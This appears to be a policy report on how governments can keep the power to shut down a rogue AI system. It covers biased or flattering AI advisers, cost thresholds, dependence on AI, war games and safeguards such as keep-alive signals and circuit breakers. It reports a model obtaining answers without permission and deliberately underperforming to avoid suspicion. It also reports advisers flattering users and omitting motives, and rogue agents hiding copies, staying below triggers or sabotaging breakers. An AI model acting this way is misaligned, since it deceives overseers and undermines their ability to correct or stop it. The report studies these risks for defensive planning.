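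They also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The researchers count a monitor in live use as a kind of grader. If an AI adviser has learned that calm reports get good ratings, it may keep producing them in an emergency. An adviser might instead raise too many warnings if staff praise every one.

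### Answers that please the boss

An AI adviser can also lean towards the interests of the person it works for. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether an imaginary company should cut spending on research or marketing. A cut would raise this year's income but do some harm to the company's future. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was either just above the target or $30,000 short. So and Imas told all the models to be objective and, for each forecast, changed only whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

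When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget, while those that reported to the auditor recommended cutting 4.3 points more. The gap is small and statistically uncertain. It was larger in a follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive. They recommended cutting 12.2 points more when the chief executive's bonus was at risk and 4.2 points more when a colleague's was. Three of the original eight models showed no sign of favouring the chief executive.

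One model's reasoning text included the statement that the bonus "should not be the primary driver" of the decision. The recommendation it sent to the chief executive was to end the research programme, with the departure of a lead chemist given as the reason and no mention of the bonus. According to So and Imas, one example can't explain why the two texts differed. A minister who had championed an AI system would have a similar personal interest in keeping it on, and might receive a recommendation that didn't mention that interest.

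AI models often flatter people who ask for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. According to the study's 2025 preprint, participants trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person in a dispute. An AI adviser briefing a hesitant leader might similarly leave out the hospitals that a rogue system had already broken into.

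Some models push in the opposite direction. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 questions with no agreed answer to six models. They first made each model choose a side, then had a user who leaned one way ask for help. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user's view, while Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not disclose that the model favoured a side.

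A shutdown decision is partly a question of fact, so these results may not carry over completely. But officials must also weigh a danger against the loss of a service, and there is no agreed way to do that. Two leaders with the same evidence and doubts could receive different advice because their governments had bought different models, and neither would learn why from the replies.

### Do AI systems favour other AI systems?

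Language models tend to rate AI highly. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for lists of five recommendations on investments, studies, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. They also asked the models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimates by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than the jobs matched with them.

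Recommending a career in AI is very different from protecting a dangerous system, and the models may only be repeating the enthusiasm in their training text. The salary result is still a reason for caution about the estimated cost of losing the AI system in a shutdown briefing, because a model that overrates AI might set that estimate too high.

An AI adviser might also trust machines over people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which models saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, then bet on one of the two. The models often bet on the algorithm even when the human had been much more accurate. By the researchers' fitted estimates, a smaller model had only about a 31% chance of betting on the human when the human was better.

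When they repeated the test in January 2026 with newer models, that chance was about 93%. The newer models may still slightly prefer algorithms. When asked directly whom they trusted, they rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would explain. But when the models had a track record to examine, they mostly followed it. An adviser like this could help an official decide whether to trust a worried engineer or a monitor that showed nothing wrong, if both had track records to compare.

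Consulting a rival company's model may not remove a bias that most models share. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them about 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text. The measured difference was about two percentage points, and the data could not reliably reveal a difference smaller than about 3.5 points.

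If a suspect system sends a fluent incident report and an engineer sends a hurried note that contradicts it, a rival's model might rate the report as more convincing because of how it reads. Żatuchin's second dataset suggests that copies and relatives of the suspect system pose an additional problem, because models in that dataset did prefer passages that they or a related model had written, by about 15 points. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage also restates what the model already treats as true. A copy of the suspect system may likewise accept the system's account because it matches what the copy already treats as true.

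### Advice under a deadline

Researchers have put AI models into many simulated international crises. Two groups reported in 2024 that the models of the time tended to escalate, and one of them found the models more aggressive than American national security experts. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis simulations at Stanford, said it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", according to Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*. She had also heard senior commanders ask for an AI system that could use the results of past war games to give them the solution in a crisis.

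*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed recent war games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, without seeing the other's choice, each side chose from a list of actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list, even when it was losing.

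The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that escalated further in a turn. The models were also playing leaders who wanted to win, not advising a leader who was unsure what to do. Full nuclear war broke out three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, a random accident built into the game turned a less extreme choice (a smaller nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in the other) into full nuclear war.

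Payne's finding about deadlines matters more for a shutdown. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. The scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate their effects. Even so, an adviser that seemed cautious in trials without a deadline might recommend something drastic when an official has an hour left, such as cutting off a whole data centre when blocking a few accounts would do.

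The models' forecasts had a similar weakness. They often predicted an opponent's next move well, but made some of their worst errors near a deadline. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often didn't do what it announced, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

These results do not show that models generally favour drastic action, since most of the models leaned towards doing nothing in the moral dilemmas described earlier. A model's recommendation seems to depend a good deal on the setting, so an official cannot use either set of results to predict which way an adviser would lean on a shutdown.

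Singer thinks research like Payne's misses the point, because political leaders have too much confidence in themselves to follow a machine against their own judgement. That is probably true of a leader who already has a firm opinion about nuclear war, but it is less reassuring when a leader has never thought about how to stop an AI agent and gets most of the facts from a briefing. Singer also writes that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas raised, and an AI adviser can offer one within seconds.

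### The case for AI advice

Supporters of AI advisers can fairly argue that human analysts alone may be too slow. Suppose a rogue agent has broken into 300 organisations and each has 100,000 lines of relevant records. A hundred analysts, each reading one line a second without a break, would need about three and a half days. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent adapts faster than the people defending against it, so the records would be out of date before the analysts finished. Without AI analysis, a leader might be unable to tell which system was responsible, and so could not make the factual finding that an emergency order may require.

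Armed forces already use AI for problems of this size. According to Singer, American and Israeli forces used it to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts in the 2026 war with Iran. Faster analysis could also make a leader more willing to act, because an earlier warning leaves more time to decide. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have provided at least one extra day before the Hugging Face breach.

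AI analysis can make a shutdown order easier to give. An official who knows only that a dangerous AI agent is running somewhere in a data centre has to choose between cutting off every customer and waiting. If an AI adviser can list, say, the 40 accounts and six machines the agent is using, the official can block those first. Many people would readily cancel 40 accounts but hesitate to cut off a hospital that relies on the data centre.

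An AI adviser may also challenge wishful thinking. When asked, the models in the study by Pradhan and colleagues argued either side of a question at nearly full strength, regardless of which side they had chosen. A leader who hopes the problem will go away can therefore ask for the strongest case for an immediate shutdown, and the model has no career to protect. For example, a model would have drafted the missile trade proposal that Kennedy's staff did not prepare.

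*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested advice from an AI model across a broad set of decisions and found that it tended to improve people's judgement, even though the model's language was measurably flattering. Making the model more flattering weakened the benefit but did not reverse it on average. According to the paper, flattery might do more harm when a choice touches a person's identity. That may apply to a president who has staked their reputation on an AI programme, but probably not to a duty officer sorting alerts.

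### Finding a problem and clearing a suspect

The case for AI advice is strongest when people can check what the adviser tells them. If it reports that the agent paid itself through a particular bank account, the bank can confirm the payment from its own records. The official then doesn't have to trust the adviser, and a wrong lead wastes perhaps an hour. Checking works even if the adviser is biased, although a hostile one could send staff after a long series of false leads.

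The sceptics are right that an AI adviser's reassurances are hard to check. No single record confirms that an agent has no other copies, or that a system is not hiding anything. Estimates of the damage a shutdown would do are also hard to check in an emergency, and flattery and a high opinion of AI would do the most harm by distorting them. A second opinion from a separate adviser helps only if that adviser also has separate data.

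With the earlier threshold of 10%, both sides can be right about the same technology. Suppose nobody suspects a system and the chance that it is compromised is only 2%, so no sensible official would shut it down. If a separate AI monitor catches 80% of compromised systems and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, a warning from it would raise that chance to about 25%, which is above the threshold. But suppose other evidence has already raised the chance to 20%. A reassuring report from the suspect system should then barely change the estimate, and an official who believed the report would leave the system running when the risk was high enough to shut it down.

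## Does dependence on AI make a shutdown too costly to order?

A leader with good evidence that an AI system is dangerous may still leave it on because switching it off would do too much harm. Suppose the system schedules a country's freight trains, checks its hospital prescriptions and balances its power grid. The law lets the leader stop it and engineers can reach the switch, but nobody has run those services without it for years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

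### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how dependence changes the decision. Let p be the chance of a disaster if the system stays on, L the loss the disaster would cause, e the share of that loss a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of shutting down. Leaving the system on has an expected loss of p × L. Shutting it down costs C for certain and still leaves an expected loss of p × L × (1 − e), because a shutdown rarely prevents everything. The shutdown is therefore the cheaper choice when:

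p × L × e > C

Dividing both sides by L × e gives the threshold, C / (L × e). The leader should act once the chance of disaster exceeds it. Suppose the disaster would cost $5 trillion and a shutdown would prevent half of that loss.

| Cost of shutting down | Share of the loss prevented | Shut down if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50% | 2% |
| $200 billion | 50% | 8% |
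| $200 billion | 25% | 16% |
| $200 billion | 4% | 100% |

The system is equally dangerous in the first two rows, but the country relies on it more heavily in the second. A leader who faces a 5% chance of disaster should shut it down in the first case and leave it on in the second.

The last two rows show the effect of delay. Once a rogue system has spread, stopping the original machines doesn't undo the harm already done elsewhere, so e falls. If a leader delays a $200 billion shutdown until it would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the chance of disaster must be twice as high to justify it. If the shutdown would prevent only 4% of the loss, even a certain disaster would not justify it.

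An AI adviser can influence this decision without misjudging the danger, because the estimate of C, the cost of a shutdown, also comes from a briefing. Suppose the chance of disaster really is 5% and a shutdown would cost $50 billion, but an adviser that overrates AI puts the cost at $200 billion. The leader leaves the system on because $200 billion is more than the expected saving of $125 billion, when the true cost is less than that saving.

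The dollar figures are only illustrations, and a real leader would not know any of the four numbers well. A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that the rule counts only costs to society, while a politician also weighs the blame. At a threshold of 2%, a leader who followed the rule correctly could order 49 needless shutdowns for every necessary one. The public would see the outages but not the disaster that the necessary shutdown prevented. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects the immediate costs of restraining AI to be the most noticeable ones, even where the risks of carrying on are larger.

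People don't agree on how to value some losses. If L includes human extinction, they can argue for almost any figure, and a large enough one would justify a shutdown at the slightest suspicion. The rule also treats the decision as a single choice between on and off, and leaves out the risk of waiting too long. Barnett argues that nobody can currently identify points of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early.

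### How the cost rises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect dependence on AI to grow through a series of small, sensible decisions. A company that hands its scheduling to AI works faster, so its competitors do the same, and soon only more AI can keep up. They compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense losses. They argue from where competition leads and do not measure how dependent any particular service has become. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, gives organisations a milder warning, advising them to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt daily work around the world.

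The Polish doctors' results without AI suggest that people also lose the skills they would need to take over. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skill drops suddenly once AI becomes good enough and recovers only slowly after the AI is gone. The model is not a study of real workers. If it is roughly right, the harm from a shutdown could rise sharply within a short time, and a leader relying on last year's estimate would not know.

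Rivalry adds to the cost of a shutdown, because a country that switches off its best system may fear that a competitor will pull ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. They write that the physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They are discussing whether to let AI systems take over AI research, but the same fear would affect a decision to order a shutdown. In the example above, a leader who valued a rival's gain at $50 billion would add it to the $200 billion cost, raising the threshold from 8% to 10%.

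The staff who plan the shutdown may need AI as well. They have to work out which hospitals, banks and power companies use the system, which of them have substitutes, and in what order to disconnect them. If only the suspect system can do this quickly, the planners must either leave it running until the plan is ready or cut it off without knowing what will fail.

These costs are higher for an emergency shutdown than for a halt to AI development, because a shutdown stops a system that people are using. Barnett would ideally have governments restrict the training of new systems but let existing ones keep running, so services that depend on the existing systems could continue.

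### Eight months to replace one AI model

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace an AI system that staff rely on. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models to analyse intelligence through the Maven system and had to switch to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report. The dispute began when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request for fewer limits on military use of Claude. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply-chain risk.

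The US Defense Department planned to remove every Anthropic product by the end of August. It missed that date because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's reporting. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department would soon move its classified work off Anthropic's products too. The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

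This was a contract dispute, so the department could keep using Claude while it prepared replacements. In an emergency, it could presumably have cut Claude off within a day and put up with the disruption. The eight months are therefore better evidence of how long that disruption might have lasted than of how long a shutdown takes. The department could also turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it would have no such replacement if the danger came from a flaw common to all the leading models.

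### Financial regulators that cannot manage without their AI

Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, describe how an authority could lose the option of switching off its own AI. In Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A financial authority uses AI for routine supervision, such as detecting fraud. Data are plentiful, the rules are clear and mistakes are cheap, so the AI does well.
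2. Its success earns trust, and managers give it harder work because it costs much less than people do.
3. Eventually it advises on financial crises, where it has little to learn from. A typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in about one year out of 43.
4. Officials insist that the AI only gives advice. But they may not understand how it represents the financial system, and it may offer them a choice between one sensible course and one disastrous one. In practice they have to accept what it recommends.
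5. The authority can no longer control the system without the AI. Turning it off may then be impossible, because it performs vital functions and the risk of disaster seems unacceptable.

The fourth step matters most for a leader who expects to keep control by confining AI to an advisory role. Danielsson and Uthemann think the AI would end up making the decision "whether we want it or not". They note that human advisers also present choices in this loaded way. But a finance minister who did not understand the AI's picture of the markets would find it harder to propose an alternative than Kennedy did with the missile trade.

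Danielsson and Uthemann also expect regulators and banks to buy their AI from the same few companies. A regulator that used the same AI system as a bank might not recognise that an action the system recommended to the bank was harmful. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different systems from the firms they supervise.

They reason from incentives, not from an actual case of such dependence. At the time, they had only anecdotal evidence of how authorities used AI, which suggested mostly routine forecasting and data processing. Their argument doesn't require AI to plan to make itself necessary, though their statement that "AI optimises to become irreplaceable" sounds as if it does. Managers who keep cutting costs would produce the same dependence.

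### Unable to shut down, or only unwilling

The hazard analysis *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists dependence among the reasons a human controller might fail to act. In this scenario the controller knows that the system should go offline but will not take it offline. The analysis describes several kinds of dependence:

- Economic: a company earns its revenue from the system or needs it to compete.
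- Operational: critical services would suffer serious disruption without it.
- Political: powerful investors resist limits that would reduce their returns.
- Psychological: decision-makers have staked money and reputation on the system, so they resist admitting that anything is wrong.

These kinds of dependence affect the cost threshold differently. If hospitals would fail without the system, C really is high, and a leader may be right to leave it on. An investor's lost profits also count toward C, but they are probably small compared with a disaster on the scale of the example. A leader who gives them too much weight puts a supporter ahead of the public. Psychological dependence also distorts p, because someone who cannot admit that the system has a problem will underestimate the danger.

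An outsider would struggle to tell these cases apart, because a leader under political pressure can also cite the risk to hospitals. An AI adviser asked about the drawbacks of a shutdown could supply such examples.

The analysis catalogues what could go wrong but doesn't show how often dependence stops people from acting. It also leaves out systems in which AI assists the human controller, the arrangement that matters most here. An official who depends on AI to judge whether to stop the services, as well as to run them, has a second reason to hesitate that the analysis doesn't cover.

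### What RAND's players wanted to know

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

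In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer networks worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

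In all four runs, the players doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They meant shutting down the machines under attack, such as vehicles and power equipment, not turning off an AI model at its developer. They asked which of these systems were most at risk and whether officials could stop only those. They also wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug first, but nobody had one, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors.

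The players expected their emergency measures to have serious side effects on the economy and society, and asked for estimates that the exercise could not give them. They therefore didn't know C in the threshold rule, and because they were unsure whether a wide shutdown would work, they didn't know e either.

They also needed outside help to understand the attackers. Many players noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might have to rely on AI developers to analyse a rogue agent quickly. It would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against future attacks of this kind would require AI, and they wanted a plan to keep AI research going during a cyberattack. A government in that position would be trying to shut down some AI systems while protecting others.

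Despite the uncertainty, players who feared further attacks said they would lean towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. When the second turn revealed a rogue AI, the players looked for ways to attack it, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They were more divided over who was responsible, and they saw the responses each answer called for as incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

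The exercises did not test AI advice, since human experts briefed the players and no group received an AI briefing for comparison. The players also faced no real blackout or angry voters, so they may have been bolder than real officials would be. The report does not give the number of players who favoured a shutdown. Girven, of RAND, describes the wider series, 52 runs of nine scenarios, as preparation rather than prediction. The exercises are useful for showing what experienced people found they did not know.

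### The players who unplugged everything

In a different exercise in Washington, the players did agree on an international shutdown and unplug all the servers. The exercise drew on AI 2027, a published story about how AI development could get out of hand, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. By one player's account, an AI system went rogue before the shutdown in a way nobody could miss.

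The players still lost. They took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off every other AI system that might have helped fight it. At the end, most of the players thought it would outmanoeuvre them.

The players were willing to accept the full consequences of a shutdown, but it prevented very little of the loss. This was one game, and the outcome depended on the players' judgement of what a superintelligent system could do from a handful of machines. It doesn't show whether dependence makes leaders reluctant to order a shutdown, since these players weren't reluctant. But it does suggest that a total shutdown, unlike a narrower one, would take AI away from defenders who need it to find the remaining copies.

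### Costly shutdowns that went ahead

The best counterargument is that governments do shut down systems they depend on when the danger is plain. On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Less than an hour after the first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center, he ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission called the order unprecedented. Controllers guided about 4,500 aircraft to safe landings. Commercial flights did not resume until 13 September, and Congress soon gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation and offered $10 billion in loan guarantees.

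Danielsson and Uthemann note that exchanges halt trading when prices collapse suddenly, but they doubt that such a simple measure would work against AI strategies that operate across many markets. They also describe governments in severe banking crises overriding ordinary law, with the courts' acceptance, when it stood in the way of a rescue. This weakens their own claim that switching off an indispensable AI system may be impossible, because leaders who feel that a catastrophe is close will sometimes take steps they would have ruled out shortly before.

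Anthropic's withdrawal of its two newest models in June 2026 shows that a company can also cut off AI customers within hours. But its older models were still available, so users could switch to those.

Sliney's decision was easier than the one a leader might face over AI. Three aircraft had already hit buildings, so nobody had to be persuaded that the danger was real. The controllers could land the remaining planes with radar and radios they trusted and used every day. If they had needed the system under suspicion to land 4,500 aircraft, shutting it down at once could have caused the crashes they were trying to prevent.

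The FAA moved more slowly when the danger was harder to see. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and that December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the model three days later, after China and the European Union had. The danger from a rogue AI agent that hides its activity would be more like the 737 MAX's than the hijackings', because leaders would have a worrying estimate while the service still seemed to be working normally.

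## What arrangements would keep the shutdown decision with people?

A new law can authorize an official to order an emergency shutdown, but it doesn't help an official who can't find the machines or doesn't believe the warning. Most other proposals protect officials' ability or willingness to use that power. Some give leaders facts and options that don't depend on the suspect system, and others change what happens if nobody gives an order.

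### Evidence from outside the suspect system

Independent evidence mainly protects a leader's willingness to order a shutdown, because the leader can act with more confidence on a report that the suspect system could not have influenced. It also supports the leader's legal power to give the order where a statute requires a finding of fact.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems officials face without their own technical experts. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. The players could not evaluate the model themselves, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, which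 might be biased. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. Afterwards, officials wanted their own technical experts. The scenario involved criminals misusing a model, but officials would depend on the developer at least as much if the model itself were out of control.

Human experts could check a sample of the records in such an emergency, even though they could not read them all. Suppose investigators have 30 million lines of records from the victims, and 1% of the lines contain traces of a rogue agent. A random sample of 300 lines would include at least one trace about 95% of the time. Twenty people who spent a minute on each line could read the sample in 15 minutes and catch an AI adviser that had wrongly reported no traces. The same sample would find a trace just 0.3% of the time if only one line in 100,000 contained one, and sampling also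 fails if the agent wrote the records.

The main burden is keeping people in practice at work that AI normally does faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, recommends accepting that burden in nuclear command. Somani and colleagues suggest protected channels through which AI company employees can report problems to the government, which would provide evidence with less effort.

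### A rival adviser and an assigned opponent

Officials could also consult a second AI adviser from another developer. This would add little unless they gave the two advisers different data, such as the victims' records and the data centre's traffic measurements, and kept each from seeing the other's report. A staff member would then argue for whichever option the group was about to reject. These steps would make officials less likely to lose their willingness to order a shutdown because of one reassuring briefing.

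The evidence for assigning an opponent to argue the other side is mixed. In the Cuban missile crisis, rival working groups gave Kennedy two developed plans to compare, but their debate also revived the option of a surprise air strike. Language models can argue either side of a question well, so producing a second case takes little effort. But many models share the same biases, so agreement between two of them may be weak evidence. Colleagues may also discount an opponent they know is playing a part. The opponent should have no veto, because every extra veto makes a necessary shutdown less likely.

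### Triggers and options agreed in advance

A trigger is a condition, chosen by officials before an emergency, that commits them to a response once it is met. It helps officials stay willing to act, because they are following a rule that others have already accepted. Without one, the players in the European exercises spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale that could serve as a starting point:

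| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same warning sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
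| 5 | Controls have failed, corrective measures don't work and harm is widespread |

The scale mostly measures the state of AI in general, so it would need adapting before anyone could use it to decide whether to stop one system. The hacking agent from the opening example would reach level 4 for its concealment and theft, but only once somebody discovered them. A better trigger for that case would be outside evidence, such as three unrelated organisations tracing intrusions to the same machines.

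Other groups are working on the same problem. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* gives eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when to involve other countries. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Officials also need prepared options, since improvising entirely would probably take too long, as Chatham House argues. Smith and colleagues report that the American officials and analysts in RAND's rogue AI exercises wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, but thought the United States had not done the work to produce one. Eran Kahana, a legal researcher at Stanford, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies without the right policies "have no prayer"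 of making a kill switch system work.

Fixed rules can also force a mistake. In 1983, General Perroots could not have advised his commander to wait if a rule had required American forces to match any rise in Soviet readiness. An agent that knows the trigger may also stay just below it. A trigger should therefore start a meeting or a small reversible step, and a leader should decide whether to take the most damaging measures.

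### Practice without AI

Drills in which leaders work without their AI advisers help protect people's ability to work without them, because staff find out which phone numbers, maps and skills they lack. The regular exercises that Somani and colleagues want at AI companies could take this form. The Federation of American Scientists recommends training people to think critically about AI output under stress. That requires a different drill, in which the AI is present and sometimes wrong.

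A basic exercise is easy to run. RAND's two-hour format needs only 10 to 16 players and no preparation on their part. Such exercises reveal what officials don't know, but they don't measure whether practice improves later decisions. The best evidence that practice might help is indirect. In the small North Korean experiment, one obvious mistake by the AI made people less likely to follow it. A useful drill would also include rounds in which the AI is right, so that players don't just learn to ignore it.

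### Letting operators stop a system first

Predelegation would let a duty engineer or data-centre manager stop a system before any leader hears about it. This protects the ability to shut a system down by removing the delay in reaching a leader, and it prevents a hesitant leader from holding up the first step. Predelegation is less dangerous here than it was with nuclear weapons, because people can usually undo a mistaken six-hour pause. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works in a similar way.

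Commercial pressure is a serious obstacle. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build but that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it. An engineer who expects to lose their job over a false alarm is unlikely to use the cutoff, even with the authority to do so. The employer would have to promise in advance not to punish honest mistakes.

The power also needs limits, because a careless or malicious operator could shut down a service that hospitals use. An operator might be allowed to isolate one customer's machines for a few hours but need approval to do more. Restarting should require a second person, so that someone under pressure from customers cannot quietly reverse the stop.

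### Backups that make stopping affordable

Backup systems help keep leaders willing to order a shutdown by reducing the harm it would cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable. He gives priority to food, medicines and electricity. Players in RAND's exercise also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, along with communications that a rogue AI could not compromise.

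In the earlier example, a leader faced a 5% chance of a $5 trillion disaster and a $200 billion shutdown cost. The leader was right to leave the system on, at an expected loss of $250 billion. If backups cut the shutdown cost to $50 billion, the leader should shut the system down. The total expected cost would then be $175 billion, made up of the $50 billion shutdown cost and $125 billion of expected loss that the shutdown would not prevent. The backups would therefore reduce the expected cost of that emergency by $75 billion. If one such emergency occurred every 20 years on average, they would be worth about $3.75 billion a year.

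These figures are invented, but they show why it is hard to win support for backups, since the public pays every year and may see no benefit for decades. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, in which case backups would be useful more often. Backups must also run without the suspect model, so a hospital cannot rely on a second product built on the same model.

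### Changing what happens when nobody acts

Normally an AI system runs until somebody stops it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests reversing this with a keep-alive signal built into each data-centre chip. In his example, the chip stops working unless a message from the authorities arrives every minute. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar arrangement for autonomous robots, using a coded authorisation that the hardware checks and software cannot override.

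A keep-alive signal helps officials remain able to shut down an AI system, because they can stop it by withholding a message instead of getting a command through to it. It may do less than it appears to in keeping them willing to order a shutdown. If a computer sends the message automatically every minute, the system runs until a leader decides to interrupt it. Hesitation leads to a shutdown only if a person has to renew the system's permission to run, perhaps once a day. That person might renew it out of habit, or because an AI adviser reports that all is well.

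False stops are a serious problem. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a chip that needs 525,600 messages a year would have about a 41% chance of at least one false stop in that year. Letting chips run for ten minutes without a message would prevent most false stops, but it would also give a rogue agent ten more minutes and would not prevent stops during longer network failures.

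The signal would also give attackers a new target. If they blocked it, they could stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and power companies. If they stole the secret key behind the messages, they could keep chips running after the authorities had tried to stop them. An agent could also move to existing chips without the feature.

An automatic circuit breaker stops a system when some measurement passes a limit, so the shutdown doesn't depend on a leader being willing to order it. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency is abnormal, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when conditions become unsafe. A breaker for AI agents might trip when an agent creates too many credentials or sends out too much data.

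These measurements indicate danger much less clearly than a reactor's temperature does, since a busy agent may create many credentials for good reasons. If a company runs 10,000 agents and each trips its breaker falsely once in ten years, the company will have nearly three false stops a day. Staff would be tempted to raise the limit until the breaker rarely tripped.

Gruetzemacher says that a compromised breaker should disconnect the system by default. This would prevent an agent from staying on by sabotaging the breaker, but it would also let anyone cause an outage by damaging a single breaker.

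### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher would use automatic breakers for accidents and escalate deliberately against a system that is working to undermine human control. In an accident, such as trading agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, disconnecting them ends the problem, so the breaker should be easy to reset. A hostile system adapts, so officials should impose measures in stages, each requiring higher approval than the last, and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

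He sorts the measures into three classes by their severity:

| Class | Accident | Hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little effect beyond a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, limits on computing power | Cutting networks, denying it computing power, international action |
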